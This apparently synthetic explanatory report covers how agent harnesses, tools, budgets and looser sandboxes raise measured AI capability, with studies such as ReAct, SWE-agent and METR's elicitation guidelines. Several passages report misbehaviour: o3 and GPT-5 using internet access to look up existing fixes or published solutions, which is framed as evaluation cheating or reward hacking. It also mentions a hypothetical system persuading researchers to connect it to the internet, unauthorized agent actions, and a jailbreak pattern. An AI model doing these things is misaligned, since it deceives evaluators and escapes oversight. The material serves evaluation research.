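# How AI agents gain capability when evaluation setups are widened beyond their original scope

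## What a test setup contains and what it permits

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and text is all it produces. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on this text, for example by running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations test agents to find out what they can do, especially in programming, scientific research and computer security. The setup for each test determines which tools the agent has, how much time and money it can use, and how much access it has to other machines. A model that fails a task in one setup may finish it in another, and if the setup provides generous resources and access, the model may do things that the testers never considered.

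### From one answer to a loop

For some years, the usual way to test a language model was to send it a question and have a person or a program mark its one answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls this a single-turn evaluation. The score a model gets this way, with no tools and no second step, is its unaided baseline.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop so that it can make decisions in sequence, and works out for itself how to accomplish the task. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

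In outline, the loop starts when the surrounding software sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with text that contains a request, for example to list the files in a folder. The software carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model writes its next request based on that output, and so on until it submits an answer or the allowance runs out. An agent can therefore try something, read the error message and try something else. But each step also changes the conditions for the next and, as Anthropic points out, mistakes can propagate and compound.

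Grading also changes. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may end a transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### The parts of a setup

A test setup consists of the model and its settings, the harness, the environment, the budget and the safeguards in force.

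To identify what evaluators tested, a reader needs to know the model's settings and host as well as its name. Most current models have a setting for reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate working they write before answering. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that higher effort generally improves performance at higher cost. Two companies may host the same model with different limits on how much text it can take in, or one may round the model's internal numbers more coarsely to save memory, and the results can differ materially.

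The harness is the software that makes the model an agent. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists its parts as prompts, tools, interfaces, control logic, memory, retries and validators. A harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. Many researchers say "scaffold" instead, and Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for what runs the agent and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from. Here, "harness" covers both. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the separate program that hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them.

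The environment is everything the agent acts on: machines, files, services and networks. Evaluators normally place it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside. In Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes three axes of isolation: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it can run code), host (whether it can break out into the machine that runs the sandbox) and network (which outside systems it can contact). Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for weak isolation on another. For example, a virtual machine that no program can escape offers little protection to outsiders if it is connected to the open internet.

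The budget sets how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), steps, attempts, hours and dollars the agent may use. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in ten therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. In computer security, an attacker may need only one success, so OpenAI advises evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate.

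Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocking systems that a developer places around a model. They are separate from the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, though either can stop a task.

### Intended scope and permitted scope

The intended scope of a test covers the tasks its builders mean the agent to do and the tools and systems they mean it to use. The permitted scope is everything the setup lets the agent do or reach, whether or not anyone intended it. These are working terms for this report, and other authors draw the distinction differently.

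In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know how well a model can analyse a table of sales figures. She gives the agent a shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands, and describes it in her notes as "for running Python". She leaves the network open so that the agent can install any missing Python packages. She intends the agent to use only one programming language, one data file and one package server.

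A shell runs any command that the operating system allows the agent's user account to run. The agent can read every file the account can read, including the marking script and the expected answers if a colleague left them on the machine. It can download other programs and start processes that keep running after the analysis is done. If a configuration file contains a password, the agent can try it on any machine that the network reaches. The evaluator chose the shell for one of its uses and gave the agent the others without anyone approving them. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the general point that code execution is a highly flexible way to interact with an environment and so opens up many unintended ways to complete a test.

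Suppose she adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to use the shell only for Python. This clarifies the intended scope but doesn't change the permitted scope. To reduce the permitted scope, she would have to remove the shell, restrict the account or close the network. An agent that ignores her instruction and tries to open a connection elsewhere has taken an out-of-scope action, even if a firewall stops it.

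The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real past bugs in open-source software. CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages a task required. When its staff searched old transcripts in 2025, they found two cases in which OpenAI's o3 had used that access to download a newer version of the software and read how someone else had fixed the bug. Two cases in 498 tasks barely affect a score, but internet access was available throughout, and staff discovered this use of it only by searching the transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) reports that staff also found that other organisations ran the benchmark without internet access. They had to learn this from transcripts those organisations had posted, because the benchmark's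 documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred configuration.

The intended scope can be just as hard to define. In another security test, CAISI told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw. This ban was broader than CAISI's staff intended, because they thought it perfectly reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code. A setup can also permit less than its builders intend. If a critical file is missing or a tool keeps failing, the agent scores below its ability.

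### What Apollo Research means by capability

Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems, offers a more formal vocabulary. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish what a system could ever do from what its surroundings let it do. They call the surroundings' contribution "available affordances".

| Term | Definition | Example in the paper |
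|---|---|---|
| Available affordances | The resources and opportunities for influencing the world that the environment offers the system | Access to the internet |
| Absolute capabilities | All the behaviours the system could exhibit under any hypothetical set of affordances | A chatbot in cold storage keeps the absolute capability to chat, though nobody can use it until someone loads it |
| Contextual capabilities | The behaviours it could exhibit right now, with its current affordances | A system able to browse the web cannot do so contextually while it has no connection |
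| Reachable capabilities | Its contextual capabilities, plus what it could do with any further affordances it could obtain from where it is | A system that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find a calculator online |

Under these definitions, giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones. But Sharkey and colleagues count prompts, along with the model's weights, as part of the system, so a prompt containing the manual for a piece of attack software can change the system's absolute capabilities. In their account, the programs in a harness change the affordances and its prompts change the system, and a new harness usually changes both.

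The calculator example, in which the system must first obtain the calculator, matters most for agents. An agent with hundreds of steps can use the early ones to acquire resources for the later ones, so an inventory of its tools at the start of a run may understate what it can do by the end. Sharkey and colleagues give the extreme case of a highly capable system whose only outlet is a terminal for talking to researchers. Its contextual capabilities would be small, but its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large because it might persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet.

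Reachable capability also depends on the model being tested, while permitted scope does not. CAISI's transcripts offer some evidence of this. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text), agents with command-line and Python tools could search the web for published solutions. CAISI identified three successes of this kind by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the older or less capable models in its logs. The counts are tiny and the number of runs differed between models, so this evidence is weak, but it fits the expectation that a stronger model will find uses for an opening that weaker models left alone in the same setup.

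*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later work from the same organisation, adds the term "permissions" for the authorisations a system has to use its affordances. For example, an internet connection is an affordance, and authorisation to use it for installing packages would be a permission. Despite its name, "permitted scope" is closer to affordances than to permissions in this sense, because it includes whatever works, whether or not anyone authorised it.

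### Two meanings of escalation

When people say that a wider setup "escalated" an agent's capability, they may mean that the agent scored higher on the task or that it could reach further into systems outside the task. The literature uses "capability" in both senses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account of capability as skill, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses the word for the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it can access, such as running code or searching the internet. Connecting an agent to a new service can add a capability in this second sense before anyone has measured how well the agent uses it.

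An agent's score and its reach can change independently. An agent given ten times as many attempts at a puzzle in a sealed sandbox may score higher while its reach stays the same. Opening the network for a task that doesn't need it extends the agent's reach, perhaps without affecting its score. In the Cybench cases both rose together, because agents with web access solved more challenges by searching rather than by breaking into anything. In CAISI's account of these findings, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it. Evaluators more often call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. If a report gives only the score, readers can't tell whether the agent took such a shortcut or became more skilled.

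### Why evaluators hand over tools and switch safeguards off

A capability test is meant to find out, before release, the most that a model can do, so withholding tools out of caution would defeat its purpose. Once the model is public, users will connect it to tools and harnesses that the developer never tried. Sharkey and colleagues argue that looking for dangerous behaviour in a controlled environment first helps predict what those users will find.

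Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure, because a score does not measure the claimed capability if the harness or budget prevented behaviour that the system could otherwise produce. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers could manage, and lists better harnesses, more tools and more computing time among the suitable measures.

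Evaluators also turn safeguards off because a model that refuses a task, or whose answer a filter blocks, gets the same mark as a model that cannot do it. Developers can't count on the filters holding, either. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got prohibited cyber content out of the model across all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. It therefore makes sense to measure what the model could do if its protections failed, and to test the protections separately. The drawback is that results obtained without safeguards describe a system no ordinary customer can use, so the International Network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

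Test setups tend to widen over time because one success proves that a system can do something, while a failure proves much less. A better prompt, another tool or a larger budget might have changed the result, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that behavioural tests can never conclusively show that a capability is absent. UK AISI adds that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need for a complex task, so an evaluator worried about missing something has good reason to add one more. The arguments against widening are real but weaker in practice. The International Network warns that elicitation can overfit to the test, and OpenAI warns that too large a budget in a safeguard test can exaggerate a danger.

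The more serious objection is that the test itself becomes hazardous. Sharkey and colleagues compare dangerous-capability evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study them. They wanted risk assessments before such experiments, official certification for the people who run them, and controls on reporting the results. In 2023 they thought it sensible to delay these requirements until models were considerably larger, to avoid hampering a young field. By 2026 agents under test had reached real systems. In one case Anthropic called the conditions "deliberately permissive", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026).

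## Why tools and repeated steps make a model more capable (2022 to 2024)

A model that answers in a single step has to rely on what it learned in training. It can't look anything up, run a program it has written, or correct an error after answering. A harness can remove these limits, and between 2022 and 2024 researchers began to measure what its parts contribute.

### Feedback from the environment

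*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described an agent loop that many later harnesses adopted. The model writes a thought and then an action, and the harness returns an observation. The model uses thoughts to break up the goal, track progress or revise the plan, and it can reread them at later steps, but they don't change the environment. The observation may give the model new information.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on questions of fact using Google's PaLM-540B, with no further training and a few worked examples in the prompt. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for chain of thought, in which the same model reasoned in writing without access to Wikipedia. On HotpotQA,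 whose questions require facts from several passages, ReAct scored 27.4 per cent, slightly below the 29.4 per cent for chain of thought.

To find out why, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA transcripts. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 per cent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Feedback prevented these failures but introduced others. Reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, caused 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, against 16 per cent for chain of thought. Unhelpful search results caused another 23 per cent of ReAct's failures. The best scores, 35.1 per cent on HotpotQA and 64.6 per cent on FEVER, came from harnesses that switched from one method to the other when the first gave no answer or no clear majority.

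ReAct's largest gain came in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated house. The agent succeeded in 71 per cent of games with the best ReAct prompt and 45 per cent with the best prompt without thoughts. It received an observation after every action in both cases, so this comparison measures the value of the written thoughts rather than the value of feedback. Without thoughts, the agent in one game kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

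Even the value of *ReAct*'s thoughts is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt it. If this is right, some of what looked like better planning was imitation of a good example. The objection doesn't apply to the observations, which supply facts that prompting can't.

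### Tools, memory and smaller tasks

A language model can multiply long numbers more reliably with a calculator, because it only has to identify when a calculation is needed and write it down correctly, rather than predict the digits of the answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review of such techniques, describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that was trained to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics, facts and dates. It also had a translation tool, but its translations didn't improve significantly, so access to a tool doesn't guarantee a gain.

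A programming language extends the same advantage to any procedure the model can write as code, which the computer then carries out exactly, as many times as necessary.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run may exceed that limit. External memory, such as notes, files and databases, stores the rest. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves the code for each skill it has learned and calls that code from later, more complicated programs, so it doesn't have to work out the simple skills again. Retrieval from a database of text can also sometimes make up for a model's smaller size. On one dataset in the review, a model with 172 million parameters and a retrieval mechanism predicted text better than one with 7.5 billion parameters and no retrieval. On two other datasets, retrieval made almost no difference.

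Splitting a task helps when a person or program can check each piece separately. Suppose a program needs five functions and a model writes each one correctly half the time. A complete draft has a 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent, chance of being correct, so the model needs 32 complete drafts on average, or 160 functions. If it can test each function alone and keep the correct ones, it needs an average of two drafts of each, or ten functions. The harness Parsel works roughly this way. One model describes the functions a program needs, another writes several versions of each, and the harness searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5 per cent of the problems in a programming benchmark on which two well-known coding models had solved at most 14.5 per cent.

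### Checking, retrying and choosing among attempts

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and every step must be right, it completes a twenty-step task with probability 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, and a fifty-step task with probability 8 per cent.

Suppose the agent notices 80 per cent of its failed steps and retries each of those once, again with a 95 per cent chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988. The chance that twenty steps all succeed is 0.988^20, or 79 per cent, and for fifty steps it is 55 per cent. The whole gain comes from catching errors in time to correct them, since the model is no better at a single try. This is why error messages and automatic tests are so useful to a programming agent.

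This calculation assumes that a first failure doesn't make a second more likely. In practice it often does, because the same model that made the mistake tries to correct it. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, counted failed edits in the transcripts of their programming agent. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2 per cent. If the retry in the twenty-step example succeeds 57 per cent of the time instead of 95, the chance of finishing drops from 79 to 58 per cent.

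An agent can also attempt the whole task several times. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in ten therefore has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If it has that same chance on every task in a benchmark, ten attempts at each would solve about 65 per cent of them. But an agent with an average success rate of 10 per cent might instead always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case extra attempts wouldn't solve any more.

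*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between tasks that a model solves reliably and tasks on which its chance of success is effectively zero. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would need almost 700,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real benchmarks contain tasks with a mixture of success rates. When Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on the same 300 tasks, the average score varied little, but the outcome on individual tasks could change considerably, so further attempts would have solved some additional tasks.

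The formula also holds only if someone can recognise a success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden text proves success. A research report may have no such proof, and picking one of ten attempts at random brings the success rate back to 10 per cent. An imperfect checker gives a rate between these two cases. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer it accepts. An accepted answer is then right with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09), or 53 per cent. Ten attempts yield a correct submission 46 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent with a perfect checker, and more attempts cannot raise the rate above 53 per cent.

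Majority voting needs no checker. The model answers the same question many times, and the harness submits the most common answer. Yao and colleagues raised PaLM's HotpotQA score from 29.4 to 33.4 per cent by voting over 21 chains of thought. Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and adding votes then makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

### From one answer to SWE-agent

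Programming tasks let researchers observe several of these mechanisms in a single model. The benchmark SWE-bench, from which SWE-bench Verified was later drawn, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task gives the model a report of a real problem to solve, and the model's change to the code is checked by running the project's own tests.

In the early approach, the model gave a single answer. A keyword search selected the files that best matched the report, and the model read them and wrote a change without running the code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31 per cent of the tasks this way. The same model solved 12.47 per cent in SWE-agent, the harness that Yang and colleagues built at Princeton.

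On a smaller set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67 per cent with the single-answer method, 11.00 per cent with an ordinary Linux shell, and 18.00 per cent with SWE-agent. The shell, which let the model explore the project, run code and read error messages, accounted for about half of the improvement. SWE-agent added commands designed for a language model, which let it search the project, view a file 100 lines at a time, and replace a block of lines in one step. Its syntax checker discarded edits that would have broken the program and sent the model an explanation.

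Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

| Part of the harness | In SWE-agent (18.0% solved) | Changed to | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Edit command with syntax check | Edit command without the check | 15.0% |
| Editing | Edit command with syntax check | Shell commands only | 10.3% |
| Search | Short list of all matches | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Search | Short list of all matches | No special search commands | 15.7% |
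| File viewer | 100 lines | 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer | 100 lines | Whole file | 12.7% |
| Earlier output | Last five observations in full | Everything in full | 15.0% |
| Prompt | Includes a worked example | No worked example | 16.3% |

One percentage point is only three tasks here, so chance could explain the smaller differences. Still, an agent that saw search matches one at a time did worse than an agent with no search commands at all, because it tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. Giving the agent whole files or a full record of earlier output didn't help either.

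The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the single-answer method (3.79 per cent against 1.31 per cent) but lower in SWE-agent (10.46 per cent against 12.47 per cent). Yang and colleagues had developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain the reversal.

Yang and colleagues doubted in 2024 that a larger budget would help much, because successful runs finished early, after a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. A solved task on the smaller set cost $1.67 on average, below the $4 limit, compared with $0.13 for the single-answer method. When they had another model classify the failures, about half were changes that didn't fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly, and 23.4 per cent were chains of failed edits.

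*SWE-MILE* (2026) describes two later harnesses for the same kind of work. mini-SWE-agent went back to a plain shell, while Agentless replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair, and still achieved competitive results. The choice of harness still affects newer models' scores, by up to 28 points in a comparison by Starace cited in *Mingbird* (2026). However, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

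### Measuring the gain in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from ten extra points on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For a technique such as tool use, it is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to reach the same score with a larger model that doesn't use the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on that test as much as five times the training computation would have.

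Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it, which usually gives a lower bound on the gain. The gain was above 5 in most cases and above 20 in many. The figures below come from their review.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
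| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
| Retrieval from a text database | 43 on one dataset; almost none on two others | Up to 1.1 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on several tests | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 200 times |
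| A million attempted programs instead of a thousand | Over 100 on a programming test | About 1,000 times |

Training a model to use a technique typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as its original training. The cost per answer varied much more, but this matters far less to someone who needs one success than to a company serving millions of customers. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so even an answer that costs a hundred times the usual amount is very cheap compared with training a new model. Many more people can therefore afford to improve a model's performance than to train one.

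The reviewers had little confidence in any individual figure. For one question-answering test, they assumed that scores rise by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in training. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, which they assumed had a tenth of the training. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, so they estimated its gain as equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much training. Two models are very little data for estimating such a trend. The PaLM figures for chain of thought are probably too high, because the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size and was easy to match. The reviewers found smaller gains with newer models.

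A large gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on the chosen test. When a bare model can't do a task at all, such as running a chemistry experiment, there is no larger bare model to compare with. The measure is then meaningless, which makes it least useful for the most capable agents.

More recent results also support this, though they don't quantify the computation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had an AI system build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On all four benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini with the best of these harnesses scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 without one. On one benchmark, though, the harness achieved a near-perfect score by consistently exploiting a shortcut in the questions, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work.

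### How elicitation became a duty

Davidson and colleagues concluded from their review that evaluators should use the best available techniques when they test for dangerous capabilities, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave a safety margin for future techniques. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of such a margin. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts. The low threshold makes sense because a model with that success rate has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

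In March 2024 METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, turned this advice into a procedure. Its guidelines are for measuring what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without evaluators having to make every improvement themselves. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. Evaluators improve the harness using one set of tasks and take the final score on another.

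The core of the procedure is how evaluators treat failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small, general fix would remove it. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the budget unused. Evaluators should remove all of these by repairing the cause, patching the run by hand, or counting the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. Some failures are tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may harm another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens. Evaluators can patch these, or try to solve them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

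Such judgements can be wrong or gamed. METR therefore asks evaluators to explain every imperfect run in the final test and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. The guidelines also suggest testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when given a certain password. A thorough evaluation should reveal the ability without the password. METR hadn't run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

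The procedure does more to prevent scores that are too low than scores that are too high. Evaluators may use their discretion to rerun failures, but not to reduce the total score. They may alter and rerun a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task easier than before. METR's list of infrastructure bugs includes a sandbox that is stricter than intended, but not one that is looser. This bias is reasonable in a procedure for finding dangerous abilities, and it gives evaluators more reasons to widen a setup than to narrow it.

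UK AISI took a more experimental approach. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for AISI's research teams, who should establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the development data and report techniques that didn't work. The techniques cover most of the mechanisms above, from a command line or internet access to multiple copies of a model criticising one another. AISI wants teams to correct glaring failures and try every prompting method that might help, but admits part of the work remains a craft.

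AISI also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. An amateur may know only how to write a prompt, while a well-funded group can build a harness and pay for several agents. A single maximum score does not show that difference. The institute says that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would, a range close to the typical results in Davidson and colleagues' review. It hopes that today's best-elicited results can help forecast what later models will do.

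### Does a harness add capability or reveal it?

AISI describes elicitation as a way to unlock a model's latent abilities, and much of the evidence fits that description. A harness usually doesn't change the model's parameters. The model still writes every command, and a model that can't use the tools gains little from them. Yang and colleagues tried two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, and found their performance as agents subpar. Yao and colleagues compared four methods, and ReAct prompting gave the worst results with the two smaller versions of PaLM.

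The syntax checker in SWE-agent shows how a harness can reveal capability a model already has. It stopped clumsy edits from spoiling the model's ideas for fixing a bug, but it contributed no ideas itself. Repeated attempts also reveal existing capability, since they make a rare success likely but can't help when the model has no chance of succeeding. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or directly steering the model can bring it out, and absent if it requires further training.

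That definition doesn't cover a model that succeeds because it looked something up. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, point out that prompting alone can draw out latent capabilities but can't supply missing knowledge. A search engine can supply it, and other tools can give the model other information it didn't contain, such as the result of a calculation, the output of a test or the contents of a file.

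*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case that a harness adds capability. Its example is a map of one-way links between *N* points, where the task is to find out whether any route leads from one point to another. The model only has to look up whether a direct link exists between two given points. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about the links leading out of them. It finds the answer after at most *N*² queries.

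A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of steps that build on one another. Under standard assumptions, everything it can compute in one pass falls into a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can answer every route question in a single pass, however its developers train it. Written reasoning doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because there are then few enough possible versions for a circuit to check them all at once with two more layers.

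Experiments had similar results. Gai and colleagues ran a model in a harness, then trained a second model of the same size on transcripts of the runs to test whether it could do as well without the harness. On bracket puzzles and the box-pushing game Sokoban, it never matched the first model's performance in the harness, even with more transcripts or longer training. On competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved about 31 per cent of problems by itself. A harness that called it 85 times, first to produce 64 separate solutions and then to merge them in groups of four, raised the score to 43.6 per cent. The model trained on transcripts levelled off near 36 per cent.

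But some models matched or beat the harness on their own. A version with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same transcripts, outperformed the harness. On a set of arithmetic problems, a small model matched its harness once it had learned to write out nearly all of the twenty steps. The theorem also covers only short reasoning, whereas many current models write at length before they answer. In the route example, a programmer wrote the search method into the harness and the model only looked up links, but in SWE-agent the model decides what to search for and what to do next. The proof is therefore less informative about why SWE-agent succeeds.

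Both answers are therefore right about different parts of a harness. Better prompts, clearer error messages and repeated attempts mostly reveal what a model can already do, while search results, exact computation and stored records add something it lacks. Evaluators need this distinction to judge how much protection a restriction offers. Restricting access to a tool can limit an ability that depends on what the tool supplies, but removing a prompt or interface that revealed an existing ability protects little, because users may find another way to bring it out.

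The boundary between model and harness moves as developers train models to do what harnesses once did for them. Yao and colleagues reported an early case in 2022. The smallest PaLM model initially did worst with the ReAct method, but after training on just 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts, it beat every prompting method on a model almost eight times its size. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers increasingly train into the model. An agent can therefore become much more capable even when its harness has the same tools and permits the same actions.

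## How much of a score comes from the setup (2025 and 2026)

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, and a single run can't show how much each contributed. To measure the harness's effect, researchers change it while keeping the model and tasks fixed. In experiments of this kind from 2025 and 2026, a new harness sometimes moved a model's score by 30 points or more and sometimes made no more difference than rerunning the old one.

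### Comparisons that found large differences

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data and planned three attempts at each question. One harness was a standard ReAct loop. Another had the same model act as a planner, an actor with tools, and a rater that could send an answer back. The third had the model write a full plan before using any tools.

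Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference on the 86 harder questions. It answered 56 per cent correctly in the ReAct loop and 84 per cent in the three-role harness, a gap of 28 points. But the 84 per cent excludes 43 of the 258 attempts, which were cut short by a software fault in Anthropic's interface. If those 43 count as failures, the gap is 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 22. Some would presumably have succeeded, so the true effect probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

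The ReAct loop also had a web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap reflects differences in both the tools and the loop. The planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the loop. With the lost attempts counted as failures, Opus scored only four points higher with three roles than with a single plan. Most of its gain over ReAct therefore came from something the planning harnesses shared, perhaps the search tool. The structure of the loop mattered more for other models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 20 points higher with three roles than with a single plan, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower.

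Changing the harness also makes a large difference to scores on public leaderboards. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standardised harness called SEAL. It scored 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. In SEAL, the six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, differed by only 4.9 points, about half the 9.5-point difference between the two harnesses.

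The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one harness, shows even larger gaps. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in SWE-agent and 34 per cent in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Zhang and colleagues give these figures without uncertainty intervals. Leaderboard entries can also differ in budget and settings, not only in harness.

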